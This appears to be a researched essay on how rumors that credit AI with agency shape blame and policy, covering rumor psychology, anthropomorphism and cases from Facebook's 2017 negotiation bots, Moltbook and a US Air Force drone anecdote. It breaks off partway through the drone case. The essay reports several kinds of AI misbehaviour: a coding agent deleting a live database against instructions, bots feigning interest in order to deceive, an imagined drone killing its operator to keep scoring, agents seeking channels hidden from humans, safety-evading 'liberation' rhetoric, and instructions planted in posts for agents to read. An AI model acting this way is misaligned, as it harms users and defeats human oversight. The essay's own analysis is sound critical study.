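# How public rumors attributing agency to AI shape accountability and policy

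## How rumors work, and why people see intentions in machines

Rumors that attribute agency to artificial intelligence are unverified stories in which an AI system decides, wants or does something by itself. Agency here means the capacity to act toward goals. In these stories, an AI might plot in secret, turn on its operator or apologize for what it did. Some of the stories are false, some leave out the people who set up the system, and some are accurate. They matter for accountability, the duty to explain what happened and face the consequences, because making a machine the main character draws attention away from the company that built the system (the developer) or the organization that put it to use (the deployer). They matter for policy because legislators hear them too. Psychologists and sociologists studied rumor long before AI existed, and much of what they found also applies to rumors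 about AI.

### What counts as a rumor

*Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) defines rumors as unverified statements that arise in ambiguous or threatening situations and circulate among people who find them useful. People use them to make sense of the situation and manage its risks. A rumor can be true under this definition. In the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors passed around several explanations of what had hit them. One was that the Allies had sprayed the city with a fine mist of gasoline. Another was that the bomb drew its energy from splitting small particles. This was correct, but it was still a rumor because nobody repeating it had good evidence for it.

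A rumor can start as a lie, a hoax or an error. A liar makes a claim they believe is false. A hoaxer fabricates an event, or evidence for one, to fool an audience. An error is an honest mistake, and it may never spread beyond the person who made it. These three terms describe a claim's origin, while "rumor" describes how people pass the claim around and on what evidence. Someone who repeats a hoax in good faith is therefore spreading a rumor but not lying.

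*Rumors Have Rules* (American Scientist, 2024) gives a practical reason why researchers at the University of Washington went back to the word "rumor." Calling something "misinformation" means judging it false, and calling it "disinformation" means judging that someone spread it to deceive. Nobody can reliably make either judgment while an event is unfolding. The same is true in the first days of most AI incidents, when only people at the company that runs the system have its logs.

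DiFonzo and Bordia treat rumors as declarative statements, whereas *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* describes people who pass them on as questions, hoping that someone else can corroborate them. DiFonzo and Bordia also contrast rumor with news, which a reporter has ideally confirmed, but their example of Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shows that a published news story can still be a rumor. News media reported rapes and killings in New Orleans as fact, on the word of the mayor and the police chief, and the statements later proved unsubstantiated.

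### Importance times ambiguity

The classic account comes from Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, two American psychologists who studied the rumors of the Second World War. In a 1945 paper, which Schramm (1960), in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*, reprinted, they argued that rumors on a subject circulate in proportion to its importance and its ambiguity in people's lives. Their 1947 book turned this into a formula:

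R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence.

They multiplied importance by ambiguity instead of adding them because a rumor needs both. Suppose each runs from 0 to 10. Adding the scores for a very important subject (9) whose facts are completely clear (0) gives 9, which would predict a lively rumor about something everybody already knows. Multiplying them gives 0. Likewise, hardly anyone spreads rumors about an unclear matter that makes no difference to them.

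The formula often called the basic law of rumor is not a law in the physicist's sense. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work without fitting it to counts of rumors, and ambiguity has no agreed unit. In the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani accepted that the formula has the right variables but pointed out that nobody had demonstrated the exact relationship. The argument that rumor vanishes when either variable is zero rules out a simple sum, but it doesn't establish a product, because the square root of the product and the smaller of the two numbers would also be zero. The formula is best read as a two-item checklist.

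Used as a checklist, Allport and Postman's two conditions for rumor, importance and ambiguity, fit the case that prompted them. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Americans had good reason to care about the losses and, under new wartime censorship, little reason to think they were hearing the truth. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether the losses were greater than the official report had stated, and 68 percent thought they were. Three days later, President Roosevelt gave a speech devoted to denying the rumors. Among students who had heard or read it, belief fell by 24 points, to about 44 percent; among the others it stayed at about two thirds. The students who followed the speech may have trusted the government more to begin with, so the speech may not account for the whole drop. The ambiguity in this case came from distrust, since there was an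 official figure but most of the students did not believe it.

Both conditions are easy to find in AI. In RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023), behavioral scientist Douglas Yeung argued that AI lends itself to conspiracy stories because nobody can readily explain why a system gave the answer it did, and because the large technology companies and governments that build and use it already attract suspicion. His commentary offers no data, but its reasoning matches Allport and Postman's.

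### What retelling does to a story

Allport and Postman ran experiments to see how a story changes as it passes from person to person. They projected a busy picture, such as a battle or a scene in a subway car, for an audience. Someone described it, in about twenty details, to a volunteer who could not see the screen. That volunteer told a second, who told a third, and so on through six or seven people, who were all asked to repeat what they had heard as accurately as possible. More than forty groups took part, including students, Army trainees, hospital patients and police officials.

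In the eleven experiments for which Allport and Postman plotted the losses, about 70 percent of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the steepest drop at the start. They called this *leveling*, which makes the story shorter and easier to tell. *Sharpening* is the emphasis placed on the details that remain. A subway train that stood at a platform in the picture often became a moving train. Sharpening also includes explanations that a teller adds to make the story coherent. One volunteer who heard a garbled account of the subway scene concluded that there must have been an accident, and later tellers kept the accident and emphasized it.

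*Assimilation* occurs when people change a story to fit what they already expect. One picture showed a Red Cross truck loaded with explosives, but people retelling the story usually said it carried medical supplies. Another showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man. In more than half of the experiments with that picture, the final report had the Black man holding the razor. Allport and Postman could not say whether hostility or only a stereotype caused this change.

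Leveling and sharpening would probably strip the human setup from a report about AI and keep the machine's action. Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot to play a villain, and the chatbot writes a threat. People would tend to repeat the threat and leave out the instruction, which is less interesting. Anyone who has seen a film about a hostile computer could easily fit the threat into a familiar story. This prediction extrapolates from research that used pictures of trains and battles.

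Allport and Postman listed five ways the experiments differed from real life. An audience was watching, which roughly halved the number of details people gave. The volunteers were trying to be accurate, had no personal stake in the story, retold it at once, and could not ask questions. Allport and Postman expected the first four conditions to make the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors, and the ban on questions to make them less accurate.

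Later field studies, several of which Shibutani collected, suggest that they underrated that ban. Theodore Caplow found that many reports among American soldiers in the South Pacific became more accurate as they spread, because the men checked what they heard, dropped details that officers denied, and stopped listening to comrades who had been wrong before. Warren Peterson and Noel Gist followed the talk about the murder of a 15-year-old girl and found that it gained detail, whereas the laboratory stories had lost it. Shibutani reconciled the two findings by suggesting that each item gets shorter while the number of items grows.

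Shibutani saw rumor as collective problem solving, whereas Allport and Postman saw it as a message that loses detail as it passes along a chain. In his account, something has happened, and people want to know what, but the sources they trust are not telling them fast enough. They pool the information they have, argue over it, and settle on the version that seems most plausible. How well they do this depends on the state of the group. When excitement is mild, people are critical and tend to arrive at something reasonably accurate. When it is intense, they accept whatever fits the mood. When they are bored, they pass stories along for entertainment without believing them, which probably accounts for a fair amount of what people post about AI.

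Bordia and DiFonzo tested parts of this. In *Problem Solving in Social Interactions on the Internet* (2004), they coded the discussion of fourteen rumors in online groups, from the first post to the last. Much of it was joint work, in which people asked for information, supplied it, weighed it, and said whether they believed the rumor. The best evidence on anxiety in their *Rumors during organizational change* (2013) comes from a manufacturing division that was about to cut half of its workforce. They surveyed employees four times, asking how anxious and uncertain they felt, how many rumors they had heard in the past month, and how many they had passed on. Each time, the more anxious and uncertain employees had passed on a larger share of the rumors they heard.

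A survey like that cannot show which came first, the anxiety or the rumors. An older field experiment by Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick comes closer to showing this. They planted a rumor about stolen examination papers in a girls' school, then had a girl called out of the room without explanation in some of the classes. The rumor spread at nearly twice the rate among the girls who saw a classmate called out.

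Official information reduces ambiguity only if people trust it. DiFonzo and Bordia note that people in the Soviet bloc relied on rumor because they did not believe the newspapers. An AI company that denies a story about its own product faces a milder version of this problem, because listeners would expect a denial whether or not the story was true.

### True and false stories on Twitter

None of this work deals much with speed or scale. The standard reference on those is *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). It analyzes cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that follows from it. The data cover stories that six fact-checking organizations had rated true, false or mixed, and include about 126,000 cascades between 2006 and 2017, in which some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times. The organizations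 agreed with one another on 95 to 98 percent of verdicts.

The false stories spread further and faster than the true ones. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 percent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. A false story was 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers controlled for the original poster's followers, activity and account age. Larger followings and automated accounts did not explain the gap, since people who spread false news had fewer followers than those who spread true news, and automated accounts boosted both kinds about equally.

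False rumors were more novel than true ones. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the topics of each rumor with a sample of what its spreaders had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days, and false rumors differed more from that sample. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers do not claim that novelty causes retweets, but that explanation would be consistent with the spread of rumors about scheming chatbots, which are more novel than reports of chatbots producing text on request.

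Fact-checkers may choose unrepresentative stories to check, so the team had three students independently rate 13,240 other cascades, and found nearly the same pattern. The original paper reported that falsehood travels farther, faster, deeper and more broadly, but these results are not all independent. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalyzed a large store of Twitter data, and Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* explains that false cascades are bigger, and bigger cascades are usually deeper and broader too. False stories seem to spread more because people are more willing to pass them on, not because they spread in a different way.

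A smaller Chilean dataset shows a similar pattern. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023) found that false content took 2 hours to engage 3,000 users, while true content took 6. False and true cascades showed a statistically significant difference in size but not in depth. Content classed as imprecise spread faster than true content but slower than false content, and many AI stories would belong in that class.

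### Why machines attract these stories

People will see intentions in almost anything that moves the right way. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. One woman described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a girl, who hides in a house, escapes with the second man, and leaves the first to smash the walls in a rage.

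The experimenters told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "bully" or "mean". When a third group watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, though their stories varied far more. So the shapes' movements affect which story people see much more than whether they see one.

Presumably nobody thought that the triangle had feelings. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe their film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Talk of intentions is an efficient way to describe complex movement, and people can use it without believing that the moving things have minds. The gap between description and belief is harmless with a triangle, but with an AI system it is easy to slide from describing intentions to believing in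 them, because people disagree about whether the system has goals of its own.

*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human traits to nonhuman things. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed three factors that determine when people do it. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply. People know far more about humans than about language models, so they rely on what they know about humans. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what a thing will do. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces the term to work from 1959 on the desire for control over one's environment. The third is the wish for company. Effectance motivation probably matters most for rumors, because people are more likely to see a mind in a device that malfunctions than in one that works, and malfunctions are what people tell stories about.

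An evolutionary argument supports the same conclusion. Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion, proposed that humans detect agents too readily because missing a real agent is much more dangerous than imagining one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual example that mistaking a predator for a windblown bush may be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm. The paper also cites the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who argues that human-like stories about nonhuman things are easy to remember and pass on because listeners already know how beliefs and desires work. Such stories hold up well under what Allport and Postman call leveling, the loss of detail as a rumor spreads.

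Chatbots, unlike triangles, can produce language that invites people to see a mind. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts such wording from 395 chatbot outputs into 19 types. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, wrote "Please don't hate me." The sample consists of outputs that someone had already called human-like or harmful, so it can't be used to estimate how common such wording is. But a single screenshot can start a rumor, and a chatbot's plea looks like an admission that it has feelings.

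Psychologists distinguish two dimensions of the minds people perceive in others. Perceived *agency* covers planning, self-control and moral action, while perceived *experience* covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger. The distinction goes back to a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, whose respondents compared characters that included a baby, a frog, God and a robot. The robot scored moderately on agency and almost nothing on experience. Respondents also tended to think that characters high in agency deserved punishment for causing harm, and that characters high in experience deserved protection from it. This makes accountability awkward, because a thing that plans but cannot suffer looks blameworthy, yet nobody can punish it in a way it would feel.

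### Where the blame goes

Blame is a moral judgment, separate from liability, which is the legal duty to pay for or remedy harm. *A Theory of Blame* (2014), by Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe, describes how people come to blame someone. In its path model, a person who notices that something bad has happened asks a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question.

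1. Did some agent cause it? If not, there is nobody to blame.
2. Did the agent do it intentionally?
3. If so, what were the agent's reasons, and do they justify the act?
4. If not, did the agent have an obligation to prevent it, and the capacity to do so?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools over many steps, with little human direction at each. A company's agent might delete a customer's records even though nobody at the company wanted that. A customer who asks about the company then skips the question about reasons and asks whether it should have kept backups, or could have restricted what the agent was able to delete. These are good questions, and an investigator can check the answers.

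Suppose the rumor is that the agent deleted the records out of spite. The listener gets a cause, an intention and a bad reason in one sentence. That completes the path to blame without including any human, and the questions about obligation and capacity come up only if someone starts again with the company in the agent's place. The model would predict this, and experiments on blaming AI test whether it happens.

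Some philosophers think there can be good reason to hold no human responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*, in which no human is responsible for what the machine does and the machine cannot bear responsibility either. People usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they know how it will behave and control it. But when a machine changes its own behavior through learning, nobody can fully predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor control.

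The argument's weak point is its step from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody had control". A company that releases an unpredictable system usually knows that it is unpredictable. The company also chooses to release it, how much access to give it, and whether anyone monitors it. In Malle's terms, the company can have both the obligation and the capacity to prevent a harm without foreseeing that specific harm. A responsibility gap is most plausible when no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, and how often that happens is a factual question to be settled case by case.

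The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite failure, in which a person gets blame they don't deserve. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2019, Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the criticism afterward fell on the operators and pilots, and much less on the design of the systems they had been struggling with.

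Matthias's gap predicts that nobody will be blamed, and Elish's crumple zone predicts that the wrong person will be, but the developer benefits either way. When a rumor about AI turns out to be false, clearing the machine does not by itself put the blame where it belongs, because the person using it is still easier to blame than the company that designed it.

### Four kinds of story

Some stories about AI systems acting by themselves are accurate, while others get different things wrong. The terms below classify them by what actually happened.

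| Kind of story | What actually happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | Nothing. The event never took place. | In 2023 people heard that a US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation; nobody had run the simulation. |
| Wrong cause | The event was real, but AI did not cause it. | A faulty update takes down an airline's computers (a hypothetical case), and people say that a hostile AI did it. |
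| Missing setup | An AI system did produce the output, and the story leaves out the people who prompted, instructed or arranged it. | News outlets reported that the chatbot Grok had apologized; a user had told it to write the apology. |
| True incident | An AI system took a harmful action that nobody had asked for. | In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database, against instructions to change nothing. |

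A story's category can change as evidence comes in, and early on it can often only be called a rumor. Stories that leave out the setup are the hardest to correct, because every sentence in them may be accurate. A fact-checker who asks whether the chatbot wrote the quoted words will find that it did. True incidents also involve human decisions. The Replit agent deleted the database without being asked to, but it could do so because of how people had built the product.

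## The chatbots said to be plotting in secret at Facebook (2017) and on Moltbook (2026)

In the summer of 2017, news outlets in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. In early 2026, much the same story spread about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some accounts had posted about wanting to talk without humans watching. Most of the text behind both stories was real, but both stories left out the part people had played in producing it.

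### What the Facebook researchers built

The Facebook story began with a research project on bargaining. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two bots divide a pile of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) by exchanging typed messages. Each bot had its own private point values for the items, which always added up to 10 for the whole pile. A hat might be worth 5 points to one bot and 2 to the other. If the bots failed to agree, or reported different deals at the end, both scored zero.

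The team first collected 5,808 negotiations between paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site and trained a neural network to imitate them. The resulting bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team then had it practice against another bot, using a method called reinforcement learning. After each negotiation, the training software made the words the bot had used more likely if its score was good and less likely if its score was bad.

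The score depended only on the objects, not on whether a person could read the messages, so the messages drifted away from English as both bots kept learning from each other. *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program* (McKay, 2017) reprints a quotation in which Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explains that a bot might write "the" five times to request five copies of an item. If the other bot learns to respond to that, both can score well.

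The paper mentions the drift only in passing, mostly to explain two precautions against it. The researchers let only one of the two bots go on learning and froze the other after the first stage, so the learning bot had to keep making sense to a partner trained entirely on human messages. They also gave the learning bot a round of imitation training after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. These two precautions were the whole intervention, and the team had taken them before publishing anything.

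### From a passing remark to a panicked shutdown

Facebook was the first to make the story more striking. The paper mentions a "divergence from human language," but the blog post in which Facebook announced the work, on June 14, 2017, added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating." The Atlantic covered this within two days. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) quotes the magazine's Adrienne LaFrance, who had found "a buried line" in the report and called it a remarkable glimpse of the future of language. On June 20 LaFrance published a sample, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduced. In it, a bot named Alice tells a bot named Bob that "balls have zero to me to me to me", and keeps repeating "to me". The sample is not in the paper, but many later versions of the story used it.

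In mid-July the design site Co.Design asked in a headline whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages. The line underneath, preserved in MetaFilter's *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?* (2017), ended "Then they stopped it." The article was more careful, quoting the researcher Mike Lewis as saying that the team wanted bots that could talk to people and describing the change as a requirement to use plain English. But a reader who saw only the headline and the line below it could easily conclude that someone had shut the bots down.

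The Indian fact-checkers BOOM traced how the story spread in a timeline that Newslaundry published as *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017). On July 29 the site Inquisitr took the odd exchange from Co.Design and compared it with Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day. The news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. Their readers were getting at least the fifth telling, and nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone in this chain had consulted the research paper.

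Leveling, the loss of detail in retelling, removed nearly everything that made the event ordinary. Retellings left out the frozen partner and the purpose of the project. Many reports did not mention that the bots were a laboratory experiment, not a Facebook product, or that other laboratories had seen the same thing. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel of OpenAI had published work that March on agents that develop a simple language to coordinate.

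What remained got sharper:

- The drift became a choice. In Thubron's *Facebook shuts down AI system after it invents own language*, the system "decided" that English was inefficient. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* had the bots "defying codes provided."
- The change in training became a shutdown, and then a frightened one. McKay quotes a headline in which Facebook's engineers "panic, pull plug on AI."
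- The date moved. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had quarreled in public on July 24 and 25 over whether AI was dangerous, and IANS placed the incident a few days after that. In fact the researchers had dealt with the drift by mid-June at the latest.

No source had reported the panic, which was added to the story much as Allport and Postman's volunteers added an accident to their subway scene. People who switch off a machine in a hurry are presumably afraid of something, and the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg had just given readers an idea of what that might be. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted with some exasperation that by August 1 the Sun was asking "Are machines taking over?" and Australia's Seven News was talking of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The finished story combined two of the kinds described earlier, since the drift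 was a real output with its setup missing and the panicked shutdown was an invented event.

### The reply, and how far it got

Batra came home from a conference to find the story all over social media. On July 31, Batra posted a reply on Facebook that called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and said that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. Facebook issued no general statement, but a spokesperson told Rash, for *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* (2017), that the researchers had stopped the drift because "it wasn't what they set out to investigate."

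Corrections appeared quickly. McKay's article for Gizmodo came out the same day as Batra's post, The Register's a day later, and the BBC's at about the same time, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). Even IANS, which had done much to spread the story, reported Batra's complaint on August 2, in a piece preserved by Business Standard as *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017). None of these outlets published figures showing how many readers of the original story saw a correction.

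The corrections disagreed about what the bots were doing. McKay described an efficient shorthand, while The Register described a software bug that made the bots produce nonsense. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether the messages that had drifted from English carried any information, so the reassuring version, in which the bots had found a clever code for trading balls, is also partly a guess.

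Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, put some of the blame on the corporate laboratories, telling The Register that they promote their breakthroughs in a way most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. The phrase "their own language" supports this, since it came from Facebook's own publicity and suited the fear that journalists added.

The rumor probably didn't protect Facebook, which came out of it looking reckless, but the frightening headlines about a secret language drew attention away from better questions. The paper reports that the bots learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could "compromise" on them later, a form of deception nobody had programmed. It also reports that the researchers told the Mechanical Turk workers who tested the bots that they were negotiating with other humans, and that few of the workers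 seemed to realize they weren't. The researchers chose to do this and could have been asked to justify it.

No official appears to have acted on the story, and BOOM's timeline includes no response from a legislator or regulator. On July 15, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was an existential risk and that regulation might come too late, but that was two weeks before the shutdown headlines.

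### How a Moltbook account works

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026. It looks like Reddit, except that only AI agents may post and humans may only read. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, announced that AI had written all of its code.

An agent can join Moltbook only after a person installs OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to software tools and lets it act on a schedule. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes two text files that shape the agent's behavior. SOUL.md sets its personality, including its tone, interests and limits. SKILL.md, which comes from Moltbook, explains how to use the site and suggests topics such as "start a discussion about AI/agent life." The owner then claims the agent publicly with a tweet.

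After that the agent runs on what OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. At intervals of four hours or more, it starts up, reads some posts, generates a post or comment or nothing, and then stops until the next heartbeat. The owner can also tell it to post something in particular at any time, and readers of the site see no difference between the two kinds of post. An owner who asks for a manifesto will usually get one, just as the user who asked Grok for an apology did.

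In the posts that went viral in the first week, agents discussed their own consciousness. One announced the Church of Molt, whose followers called themselves Crustafarians, and said 63 seats for prophets were still available. Others posted manifestos against humanity, or proposed private languages and encrypted channels. Musk called the activity on Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress runs beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" of recent times. A cryptocurrency token tied to the site rose by 1,800 percent.

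*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) collects headlines about Moltbook that could have been written about Facebook's chatbots in 2017. One described an AI calling on others to invent a secret language to avoid humans. Some reports stressed that the bots were doing this "without human intervention."

### Who was behind the posts

The best evidence against that phrase concerns the screenshots that alarmed people most. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, looked into three viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps. The third showed a post that did not exist. His correction is more credible because the institute had more reason than most to welcome a story about scheming machines.

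Moltbook's advertised count of 1.5 million agents was also misleading. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the company's researchers got into the site's database and found about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, an average of 88 agents per owner. The site had no limit on how fast one person could register new agents and no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI. Anyone who knew how to send a simple web request could write a post by hand and have it appear as an agent's.

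None of this shows how many posts people actually wrote or ordered. Li tried to measure that from the timing of 226,938 posts. The idea is that an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals because of its heartbeat, while an owner who steps in will disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts at gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a CoV of about 0.2, because the gaps hardly vary. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but a CoV of about 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this standard, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest were in between. The other 82 percent of accounts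 posted too little to classify.

Li then looked up the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after a roughly 44-hour shutdown that followed the discovery of the security hole.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in frequency after the shutdown | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human origin |
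| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human origin |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human origin |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.22-fold | Human origin, because of the steep fall |
| Talk of "my human" | Could not be classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by SKILL.md |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Li summarizes the viral narratives as "overwhelmingly human-driven," but the data do not support so strong a claim. The heartbeat controls when an agent checks the site, not whether it posts, so an agent that checks every four hours and skips most of its turns will have an irregular record without any human intervention. The method can also miss human influence. If an owner writes "you want to found a religion" into SOUL.md and never intervenes again, the agent will post about its religion on a regular schedule. Timing can at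 best show whether someone prompted a post at that moment, not who had the idea.

Li uses the shutdown to validate the measure but interprets it in two incompatible ways. The site canceled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted were irregular, and Li concludes that agents with attentive owners came back first. Elsewhere, Li reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped from 9.2 to 47.9 percent in the days around the restart, and claims this was because scheduled agents needed no reconnecting and resumed before the human operators did. Both patterns may be in the data, but at most one explanation can be right. The declines in the table are also ambiguous, since a joke about lobsters could lose its appeal within a week no matter who started it.

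Li's findings still support the narrower claim that the reports of spontaneous plotting had no good evidence behind them, because Li could not trace any of the six themes to an account that was clearly running by itself. Li admits that there was no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted to check the method against. The result is also weakest for secret languages, the theme that repeats the Facebook rumor, and Stewart's three screenshots are better evidence on that theme than the statistics.

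### What the agents did by themselves

Some of the posts must have come from agents that nobody was prompting at the time. Kahn attributes these to language models producing whatever is likely in a given setting, which on a forum for bots is what bots do in science fiction. The 2017 Facebook bots, by contrast, were still in training, and their language drifted because training did not penalize it. The models on Moltbook had finished training and were not learning from the site, so an agent that requested a private channel was probably imitating fictional bots rather than actually plotting.

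Batra told Kahn that the training data of these models no doubt included coverage of the Facebook experiment. "We're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo," Batra said. If that is right, the 2017 rumor influenced the posts that revived it in 2026. This seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Agents that were conspiring would have to influence one another, and there was little sign that they did. Li found that 93.8 percent of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further conversation below them. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, against 20 to 30 percent in human social networks. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached a similar conclusion by tracking how the agents' posts changed over time. The agents barely adapted to the others they interacted with, no account kept its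 influence for long, and the population never settled on a shared view. Much of the activity was also fake. Four accounts produced 32 percent of the comments that Li collected, nearly all of them on February 5. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which points to someone running a script.

Other research is more worrying. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reviews studies in which agents drifted from the personalities their owners had given them toward whatever other accounts upvoted. Some of the studies it reviews also report "liberation" rhetoric that gets around safety training, and coordinated groups of agents that extracted the secret keys to other accounts. An agent with access to its owner's email and files can do damage even if it is only imitating a villain. Kahn makes this point too, and adds that future agents that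 do keep learning from one another might well develop codes that humans can't follow.

The site's own security was the most immediate danger, though people were worrying that the agents might find somewhere to talk in private. Wiz's researchers found a database key in code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key can be harmless if rules restrict what strangers can do with it, but Moltbook had not switched those rules on. Anybody could therefore read the login tokens of all 1.5 million agents, some 35,000 email addresses, and the agents' private messages, some of which contained access keys for other services, including OpenAI's. They could also rewrite any post on the site and hide instructions in it for the agents that would read it.

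Wiz first contacted Moltbook late on January 31, and the site closed the last of the holes a little over three hours later.

The secret-plot story drew scrutiny away from more people in this case than in Facebook's: the owners who prompted their agents, the marketers with apps to sell, and anybody who gained from the rise of the token. For a few days it also made Schlicht look like the host of a historic event, though Schlicht was more obviously the operator of a website that leaked its users' data. But on February 3, less than a week after the launch, Claims Journal (2026) carried a news report on the leak and noted that Schlicht had not immediately responded to a request for comment.

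Kahn, Wiz and Li mention no hearing, bill or regulatory order that followed from the supposed plotting. Moltbook itself responded in February by adding a test meant to keep humans from posting. Meta, Facebook's parent company, now owns the site.

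## How an Air Force drone, GPT-4 and Claude were said to have acted alone

Reporters and ordinary users did most of the exaggerating in the stories about Facebook and Moltbook, but three other well-known stories came from people who worked more closely with the technology. An Air Force colonel described a test in which a drone killed its operator, though both the drone and the test were imaginary. OpenAI published an account of its model GPT-4 fooling a worker into solving a puzzle, and Anthropic published one of its model Claude blackmailing an engineer. Both models did write the messages in these accounts, in tests that people had arranged.

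### A talk in London

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held a conference on air combat in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers and warned the audience not to rely too much on AI. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, written for the Society by Robinson and Bridgewater, covers his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

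In their account, Hamilton described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say over each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. When the trainers then took points off for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

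Robinson and Bridgewater next described another American officer, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, who was writing fiction about future operations to get decision-makers thinking about technology. Hamilton was doing much the same, but in the first person and past tense ("We were training it in simulation").

Snippets of the write-up were circulating on Twitter by June 1, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). That day, DroneXL (2023) attributed the story to "official statements" about "a recent US military simulation". Defence Connect's headline, *Skynet goes rogue*, turned the Society's joking question into a statement. On June 2, an Instagram video claimed that the drone "had a mind of its own," according to Tuquero's *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation* (2023).

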